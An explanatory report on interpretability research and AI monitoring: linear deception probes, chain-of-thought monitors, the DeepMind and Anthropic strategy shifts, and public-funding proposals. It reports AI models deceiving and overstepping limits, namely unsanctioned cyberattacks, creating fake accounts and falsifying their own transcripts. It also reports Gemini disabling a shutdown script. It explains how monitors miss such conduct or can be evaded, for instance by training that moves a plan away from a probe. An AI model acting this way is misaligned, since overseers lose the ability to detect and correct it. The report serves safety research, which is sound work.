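Companies monitor agents largely by having another model read what the agents write, including their chain of thought. Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

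In that case the written reasoning was misleading, but a model may also leave its reasoning out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also cites OpenAI's finding that problems are harder to catch by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models learn to do more of their reasoning in their activations, the text they write can stay accurate and still reveal less.

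Neither finding shows that a model used this ability to conceal anything. However, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra's reasoning had also become harder to check. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent, which is one reason for a wider change in his team's priorities.

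### How a probe works as a monitor

Running an autoencoder that writes paragraphs about every token would be very expensive. The usual proposal for continuous monitoring is a probe, which turns an activation h into a single probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, b is an offset, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose h is (1.5, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of 0.82. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

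To train the probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, for example y = 1 for deceptive answers and y = 0 for honest ones. They run the model on the texts, record its activations, and adjust w and b to reduce the average of

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The model's own weights don't change.

The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed h to write its answer. If h has 5,000 entries, the probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitor with 10 billion weights would need around 10 billion multiplications per token, or two million times as many.

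In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such a probe for deception. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple material, such as statements the model made when instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. It generalised impressively from such artificial examples, but the researchers did not consider it good enough for a robust defence.

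The difficulty is again that real misconduct is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe checks a million. It catches 95 of the 100 deceptive answers but also flags 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A language model could then read the 10,094 flagged answers instead of the full million. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the real cases, people would have a manageable 176 or so answers to review, about 100 of them false alarms and 76 deceptive. The two steps together would have missed 24 deceptive answers.

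This way of combining checks that need little compute with ones that need more is useful whether or not the checks use activations. To look for further incidents, Anthropic first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out.

### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

A probe's measured error rates may not hold for other kinds of input. Google DeepMind ran into this problem while preparing probes that now help detect misuse of Gemini, its main family of models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that existing designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones.

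Length alone could make a monitor less accurate. A probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine the scores into one decision. Suppose that it raises an alarm if any token exceeds the threshold, and that a harmless token does so once in 100,000 times, independently of the others. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but the monitor can then miss a harmful passage of 50 tokens in a very long document, because the passage hardly changes the average.

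Kramár and colleagues designed better ways of combining a probe's scores over long inputs. The probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns and attackers who adapt to the monitor. Pairing probes with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy with little computation. The deployment is good evidence that internal monitoring is practical in a real product. But the probes were built to detect misuse by users, which differs from misconduct by the model itself, and a request for help with a cyberattack is much easier to label than an intention to deceive.

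### Labels nobody has and training against the monitor

The Mythos 5 incident illustrates the labelling problem. To train a probe on that transcript, someone would have to mark where the model believed it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's investigators spent weeks on that question, using replays, interviews and two interpretability tools, but could not settle it. Researchers therefore tend to train deception probes on lies they have asked models to tell. The probe may then learn to detect instructions to lie, or talk about lying, and miss cases where a model rationalises its way into harm while sounding sincere.

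A monitor can also lose its value if developers train the model to avoid setting it off. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, a probe reads only the first, and a deceptive plan appears as (3, 0). Training that penalises a high reading might remove the plan, or it might move the plan to (0, 3). The probe would then read zero, but later layers could still use the plan because training adjusts them too. Both changes reduce the penalty equally and stop the alarms, so the developer can't tell from the probe which one happened. A cautious developer would keep some monitors out of training and use them only for checking. Even then, repeatedly choosing the version of a model that sets off the fewest alarms creates some pressure to evade the monitors, though it acts more slowly.

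### How much outsiders are allowed to see

Outsiders can verify little of the internal evidence about these incidents. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but recovering the activations from a transcript requires the model's weights. The company also signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. METR has access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

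OpenAI agreed to a related arrangement in November. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the nonprofit research lab will work inside the company for six weeks from early December 2026. They will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that was never released, as well as unpublished evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also run some of their own tools on the models available to them.

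The published terms do not mention activations or weights. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce cautions that its access is not comparable to an employee's. So the pilot gives Transluce a good deal of private information about the models but does not promise access to their internals. If written reasoning is becoming less informative, assessors who can read only that reasoning will face the same difficulty as OpenAI's own monitors.

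Publication is also limited. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public might therefore not learn from the pilot about a fault in OpenAI's most advanced model until the company releases that model, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

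Other terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. The two organisations intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, which they have not yet defined.

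## Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their research aims

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain large models as completely as Nanda and colleagues had explained the addition network, an aim now called ambitious interpretability. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers accept partial understanding and judge it by how much it helps with a concrete safety task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had dropped the ambitious aim for the pragmatic one, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed by the results of ambitious interpretability so far, while Anthropic's had urgent questions to answer about models already in use. Neither team claims that complete reverse-engineering is impossible.

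### The job that sparse autoencoders failed

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would produce a readable version of any activation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits that in the first six months it learned little about whether this was possible. The researchers found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but they did not know how much the improvement mattered. If, hypothetically, one autoencoder missed 20% of the variance and another missed 15%, those figures would not show whether the second was any more useful for catching a lie.

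They learned much more by giving the autoencoders a job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the main trial in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which probes had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe gives a weight to every number in the activations. A sparse probe gives weights to only k of the autoencoder's features:

p = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b)

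The team expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily learn quirks of its training examples, such as their punctuation. A probe limited to a few readable features has less opportunity to do this, and a person can check what it relies on.

The prediction was wrong. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also generalised worse when the researchers trained it on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the probe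 needed. In AxBench, autoencoder features also did worse than a simpler method at detecting concepts.

These tests all involved a concept that researchers had chosen in advance and could illustrate with examples. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In a project supervised by the DeepMind team, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they found features that seemed to indicate whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would normally say "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for this kind of discovery, but it made research on them a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

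### Choosing a task and starting simple

The team concluded that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress unless they test it on a task. Its overall goal is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to turn out well. It asks researchers to choose an intermediate goal that would help, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that tracks this goal and can be measured on today's models. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested. A proxy task would be to try to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

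Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang started with a task of this kind. Training data sometimes contains misleading cues that developers cannot remove, such as signs that the model is in training. Casademunt and Juang tried to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

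The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought. It did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and the researchers had told it that the machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem, leaving some unsolved. The model sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even though the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

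The chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining its activations. The result is strong evidence against a stubborn preference for staying on, but it does not completely rule out a weak one, because a model with a weak preference might also obey a clear enough order.

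Researchers can start from curiosity instead of a task, provided that they test what they find. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when it is trained to reason at length. They compared such a model with the base model it came from by measuring, at each token, how much the two models' predictions differed:

difference = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the reasoning model gives token x, and q(x) is the probability the base model gives it. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 40% chance and the base model gives it 1%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the difference is about 1.18. If the probabilities were 90% and 88% instead, the difference would be only about 0.002.

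The large differences were mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered its work. The base model could continue reasonably well from "Wait", but it was bad at producing the word at the right points. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports their explanation better than suggestive examples would.

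The main danger of this approach is that a proxy task may be a poor guide to the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only picks up cases where a model writes that it should lie. This detector could score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look for such flaws in their own tasks, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's strategy, objects that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal.

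This is a serious gap, and it affects the team's leading example. Neel Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the strategy appeared, with Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But nobody could measure independently whether the steered model had stopped suspecting a test.

### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components and working out how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of the team were already working this way by September 2025, the date of the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

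Two of the reasons were the security incidents of 2026 and the declining value of reading a model's chain of thought to monitor it. This decline complicates DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method, because reading the chain of thought is one of the simplest. It is still consistent with the advice, since DeepMind recommends harder methods once simple ones fail.

Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The models that behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt mentioned Python strings are an extreme case of this problem. More behavioural tests would help, but developers cannot test every context. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's activations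 whether training has changed a general disposition or only the response to a familiar kind of prompt. If they could, developers would have a warning before the model received an unfamiliar prompt.

The team is keeping some basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now studies these questions at several levels of abstraction. A project might start with something as large as a model's working memory instead of individual features. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, places the global workspace paper in this part of the programme, along with work on emotion concepts and introspection.

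Sina also reports that Anthropic does not consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be a main line of defence, although it can catch some problems that reading the text would miss. According to Sina, AI research agents have begun to locate the components involved in some alignment problems.

### The argument that networks resist explanation

Earlier in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the ambitious aim was a mistake from the start. They think that large networks are too complex to be compressed into explanations a person could grasp, and that years of effort have produced little of practical use.

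A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A long book takes up about one megabyte, so a book-length explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of two million. Some of the weights are surely redundant, but probably not nearly enough to allow that much compression. For decades, programmers tried and failed to write rules for recognising objects or holding a conversation. If a few hundred pages of rules were enough, they might well have found them without training a network.

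An explanation could also be short only because it leaves out exceptions, which are what safety researchers most need to know about. A summary that is right about 99.9% of a model's behaviour might omit the one condition under which the model writes insecure code. On this view, better engineering will not solve the problem with autoencoders, because the part of the activations that they fail to reconstruct is the complexity that no short description can capture.

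The best reply is that although nobody will read a complete explanation of a large model, nobody needs one. Researchers can explain one behaviour without explaining the rest of the network, as the Dallas experiment showed. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably accept much of this. They recommend working from the top down, using directions that represent broad properties such as honesty, and Hendrycks helped develop such methods, called representation engineering. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting that it was being tested fits their recommendation at least as well as it fits the older programme of reverse-engineering.

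The complaint about practical returns is harder to assess because the evidence since 2025 is mixed. Google now uses probes to help detect misuse of Gemini, and descriptions of activations helped Anthropic find the training data that made a model answer in Russian. But well-designed questioning found more of AuditBench's planted faults than any tool that read the activations, and judges predicted the effect of editing a prompt no better with such tools than with the transcript alone.

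The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident also supports the sceptics. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not occur in METR's 91-page report, and found nothing about them in OpenAI's 51-page report either. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI also said its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

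Henry, who builds probes himself, draws the opposite lesson. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor that reads activations does not depend on what the agents write, though Henry acknowledges that it is not tamper-proof either. Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, but they needed either access to the probe or control over training.

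Nanda, whom Henry quotes, defends interpretability as one layer of protection among several. It can add value even if it misses many things, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the other layers. Suppose a monitor that reads the text misses 10% of misconduct and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 5% gets past both. If the probe catches only what the text monitor has already caught, 10% still gets past. A mediocre probe could therefore be worth having, but a developer has to show that it catches cases the text monitor misses. The prompt-editing result is discouraging because the tools mostly revealed what the transcript already showed.

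Nanda is also more modest than many advocates of interpretability about what it can prove. In a passage quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), he is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment but thinks a failure to find any "tells us little". He doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Hendrycks and Hiscott look largely right so far about complete explanations, but the record doesn't justify giving up on examining models from the inside. Most of the practical successes came from probes, steering directions and other partial methods.

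### Whether pragmatism gives up too much

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to DeepMind's strategy from the other side. He argued that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers are less likely to make them if they must explain in advance how their work will have an effect within ten years. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had formed them. Ngo considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than the other parts of AI safety that worried him more. But he saw it as another step towards a field that tries only to reduce risk slightly and no longer hopes to solve the underlying problem.

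Defenders of the pragmatic approach replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many researchers sincerely believe such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. They did not expect any single discovery to solve alignment, so they had not given up on a solution out of despair. Defenders also argued that curiosity had driven the development of AI too, so curiosity did not guarantee safety.

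The disagreement depends partly on how much time there is. A theory that takes 20 years to develop will not help with dangerous systems that arrive in five. The DeepMind team is uncertain when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but it gives special weight to the possibility that it is two to five years away, because that is when its work would matter most. It argues that even with 20 years left, researchers would make faster progress through shorter steps that they could check. Ngo's point about Newton is a good reply to this argument, but not to the one about short timelines. People also remember the curious researchers who succeeded and forget most of those who found nothing, so a few famous discoveries can't show that undirected research is a good bet on average.

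The DeepMind team does not want ambitious work to stop. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it would welcome a complex method that was shown to work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on reverse-engineering. Several developments since then have given these researchers some reason to continue.

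One claim is that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, notes that if most neurons mainly do one thing, understanding a whole network may be far easier than people assumed, though he considers the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero throughout training. An ordinary layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million connections. If only one in a thousand remains, each neuron has one input on average, and a person can follow the connections by hand.

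One of their circuits chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in Python, which accepts single or double marks but requires both ends to match. One neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished the two kinds. An attention head then used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind to the end of the text. This explanation resembles the one for the addition network, but the model was trained on real code.

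However, a sparse network needs much more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same performance, and the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The leading models are many thousands of times larger. In late 2025, the DeepMind team saw no sign that methods of this kind would become efficient enough for models of that size. Barez and colleagues still count sparse training among the main ways of building interpretability into a model from the start, and researchers might at least learn from smaller sparse models which mechanisms to look for in larger ones.

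The compression argument also assumes that a person has to do the understanding. If AI agents could read millions of components and answer people's questions about them, nobody would need to hold the full explanation in mind. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at Transluce to train a model on a large collection of experiments on another model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. People could then ask it, for example, whether the other model has an aim that its own answers would not reveal. This was still a plan in July 2026, and it could succeed without the kind of circuit diagrams that ambitious researchers want.

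AI agents can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve their results.

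This success may not carry over to interpretability. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks could measure, so an agent could tell whether a method had worked. An agent that explains a circuit has no such score, and it could produce thousands of plausible explanations faster than anyone could check them. Causal tests would catch some of the mistakes, as they do for human researchers. The results also partly support the sceptics, because the agents reduced the faults through training without having to explain what had caused them.

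### What the two teams still disagree about

The two teams now agree on most practical questions, including the value of simple methods and studying the newest models. They differ most over when to introduce a measurable task. DeepMind wants researchers to have one from the start or find one soon, and aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising. According to the DeepMind team, Anthropic's Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during research, and worries about focusing on them too much.

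His team's record gives him some support. The work on steering Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. Another project began with a vague question about what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is, and continued for a month or two without a clear goal. The team eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, which suggested testing whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit might have ended the project too early.

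The two companies also differ over autoencoders. DeepMind made research on them a lower priority in 2025, while researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme were still designing new versions in June 2026. The difference is one of degree, because DeepMind still uses autoencoders to generate ideas, and Anthropic has put much of its recent effort into other tools, such as the Jacobian lens.

DeepMind's researchers think Anthropic's open-ended work has succeeded partly because Lindsey's team is among the first to examine each new Claude model and can read private records of its training. The team is therefore likely to come across something important wherever it looks. Researchers who study older public models cannot count on that, and the DeepMind team thinks most of them need stricter limits on their curiosity.

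## The case for public funding

Much of the evidence so far comes from a few companies that can examine their own newest models and decide how much to share. Some researchers and policy writers want governments to fund interpretability research outside these companies, or at least to encourage more of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that this research is urgent, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A month earlier, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had advised the US government, which was preparing a national plan for AI, in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes a longer list of policies in its memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

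Only the submission and the memo call for public funding. Amodei asks companies and researchers to do more, and wants governments to help through disclosure rules and export controls.

### Four premises

The argument starts from the claim that AI is improving faster than anyone's understanding of it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found about 3% of the concepts, though the true share was probably nearer 1% because about two-thirds of the features never became active in testing. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

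Advocates argue that this ignorance makes AI both less safe and less useful. On safety, Amodei points out that a deceptive model would hide its deception from testers. He compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is unreliable. Developers also have to find jailbreaks by trial and error, but might be able to block them systematically if they could see inside the model.

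Supporters argue that interpretability could make AI more useful. The Federation of American Scientists repeats a 2021 warning from a bipartisan US commission that leaders will not adopt unpredictable AI systems and Congress will not fund them. Bau and colleagues compare interpretability to biochemistry, arguing that drug companies succeed because they understand genes and molecules, not because they breed new organisms blindly. Amodei adds that lenders cannot base mortgage decisions on models that nobody can explain, because the law requires them to give reasons.

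The safety argument is more convincing than the adoption argument. *AI Forge* (2026), a report by DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes AI as already becoming part of warfighting, so military leaders have evidently not waited to understand it before using it. A mortgage lender can instead use a simpler model whose calculations anyone can follow.

The memo also lists three uses for interpretability: updating a model's outdated facts, making it forget secrets it has memorised, and blocking jailbreaks. Attempts at the first two have had mixed results.

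The third premise is economic. Once a discovery about how models work is public, every company can use it, including those that paid nothing towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study costs $10 million and would save each of six companies $4 million. Together they would save $24 million, but a company that paid for the study alone would lose $6 million, so each would prefer that one of the others paid. A government can pay for the study and publish the results. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, argued for federal funding of basic research in general in its own submission to the US government, and named interpretability as one area that would benefit.

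Interpretability fits this argument only in part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all pay for their own research, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. If he is right, companies have a good reason to pay for some of the work themselves and to keep some of the results private. The case for public money is strongest for work that no company gains much by doing, such as testing companies' claims independently, building shared benchmarks and publishing results that show a popular method does not work.

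Lastly, advocates argue that academics can contribute at modest cost. Amodei thinks many parts of the subject don't need huge computing resources, and he urges neuroscientists in particular to consider it, since data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain. Bau and colleagues see a greater need for computing, and want the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense to build dedicated resources for interpretability.

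Both can be right, because the cost depends on the model. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $15,000, which many university groups could afford. They could not afford to do the same for a leading model, and the company usually would not give them the weights anyway. Bau and colleagues complain that researchers studying how models reason had turned to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own models.

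### Amodei's timetable in December 2026

Amodei argues that interpretability research is urgent because very powerful AI may arrive before the research matures. In April 2025 he bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The memo attributes the 5 to 10 year estimate to "AI companies", but its only source is Amodei, so it is not independent evidence.

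On these dates, the scan would be ready between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the AI it was meant to examine. Amodei suggested that export controls on chips could give the US and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. But even two years is less than the shortest gap of three. Companies would also have to slow down, and Amodei doubted that they would, even within democratic countries. His argument therefore depends mostly on speeding up the research, and on his view that every advance helps even if the scan is not finished in time.

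By December 2026, AI had advanced about as fast as he expected. Agents had outperformed experienced researchers at training known faults out of a model, and had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. People can disagree about whether this amounts to a "country of geniuses", but the forecast looks much better than it would have if progress had stalled.

Interpretability has not kept pace. Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is a few weeks away if it means the start of 2027, or a year later if it means the end. Internal methods have helped to explain a few faults, but they did worse than well-designed questioning in AuditBench, so detecting most problems reliably would take a large improvement in a short time. It is too early to judge the forecast of 5 to 10 years, which cannot fail before 2030.

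One of Amodei's reasons for investing is also out of date. He wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real situations, and that interpretability was the most likely way to get a "smoking gun". The fake accounts that Mythos 5 created in 2026 are evidence of deception outside a simulation, though not of a general desire for power. Interpretability might still help to explain such behaviour, but investigators did not need it to establish that the behaviour happens.

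### How the proposed policies would work

Most of the instruments in the table come from the memo. Bau and colleagues propose standards, grants, and computing resources, while Amodei proposes disclosure rules.

| Instrument | How it would work | What officials would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | An agency pays for a promising project in advance | Nothing new, since reviewers judge the proposal |
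| Prizes | An agency pays whoever meets a target | Whether an entry meets the target |
| Tax credits | A company that does interpretability research, or uses interpretable AI, pays less tax | Which spending or systems qualify |
| Advance market commitments | The government promises to buy a tool that does not exist yet | Whether the tool meets the specification |
| Research agreements | Agencies and companies look for weaknesses together and try to fix them | Whether the weakness is gone |
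| Procurement preference | Agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI | How interpretable each system is |
| Disclosure rules | Companies publish how they used interpretability before releasing a model | Nothing to publish, but a common measure to compare companies |
| Standards | A public body agrees methods of access, security and testing | Depends on the standard |

Procurement preference depends most on knowing how much understanding a system reduces its risk of failure, which no agency can currently estimate. The memo suggests that agencies count an opaque system's possible weaknesses as part of its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an opaque system costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a failure costing $40 million. Its expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 40, or $12 million. A more interpretable rival costs $11 million. If understanding the rival halves the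 chance of failure, its expected cost is also $12 million. If it cuts the chance by only a tenth, the rival's expected cost is $12.8 million, and the agency should buy the opaque system.

The memo acknowledges that procurement preference requires ranking companies' interpretability efforts, that such a ranking is difficult to define, and that even standard metrics may be premature. Part of the difficulty, according to Barez and colleagues, is that researchers judge autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they use, but judge circuits by how faithfully they reproduce behaviour, so the scores are not comparable. A poor measure could also do harm. Google DeepMind learned little from reconstruction accuracy about whether its autoencoders were useful, so if a government had rewarded that accuracy, companies could have collected the money without making any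 model safer.

A prize could avoid the problem by rewarding a useful result, whatever method produced it. For example, an agency could secretly plant faults in a set of models and pay the team that found the most without raising too many false alarms. This would be a fair test, but judging by the AuditBench results, a team that asked the models good questions might well win. Advocates who want the money to go to interpretability would then have to restrict the methods teams could use, which would make the prize less useful to a government that only wants to find faults.

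Tax credits have a different weakness, because they reward spending. A 20% credit on $50 million of research costs the public $10 million even if the company would have done the research anyway. Companies would also have a reason to label ordinary testing as interpretability research. Research agreements don't need a general measure, because agencies and companies can both check whether a particular attack still works. Agencies contribute knowledge of threats to national security, and companies contribute access to their models.

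Amodei opposes requiring companies to scan their models, at least for now, because the methods are so undeveloped that a law could not specify what companies should do. He would rather they publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, so they can learn from one another and the public can see which companies act more responsibly. According to the memo, companies should disclose this information, but disclosure probably would not be enough to rank them, because a company could truthfully publish a long account of internal tests that would have missed every serious fault.

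Bau and colleagues want a working group on interpretability and control at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They are mainly concerned with access to AI models, which does not require measuring how well anyone understands them. Their example to follow is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service for researchers. Researchers send code to the secure system where an AI model runs. The code can read or change the model's activations, and the researchers get back the results but never the weights. The provider can monitor the code and limit how much data leaves. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 2,000 days.

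This is probably the most practical of the proposals for outside researchers, since it addresses a known obstacle and does not depend on any one theory of interpretability. Companies would still have to agree to it. They may worry about exposing secrets other than the weights, and access to activations could help someone design attacks. Bau and colleagues also overpromise in writing that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Researchers with access to every activation have not yet completely explained any large language model.

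### What the US government did

In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) adopted the argument about adoption almost entirely. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness notes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends three actions:

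- a technology development programme led by DARPA, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST
- priority for fundamental advances in these subjects in the next national plan for AI research
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security

The section provides no money for any of them, and it does not mention tax credits, a procurement preference or a standards working group. Elsewhere the plan proposes a procurement toolbox to help agencies choose among AI models, but it does not favour interpretable ones. After the plan was published, the Federation of American Scientists noted that it had already argued for such a preference and for research agreements.

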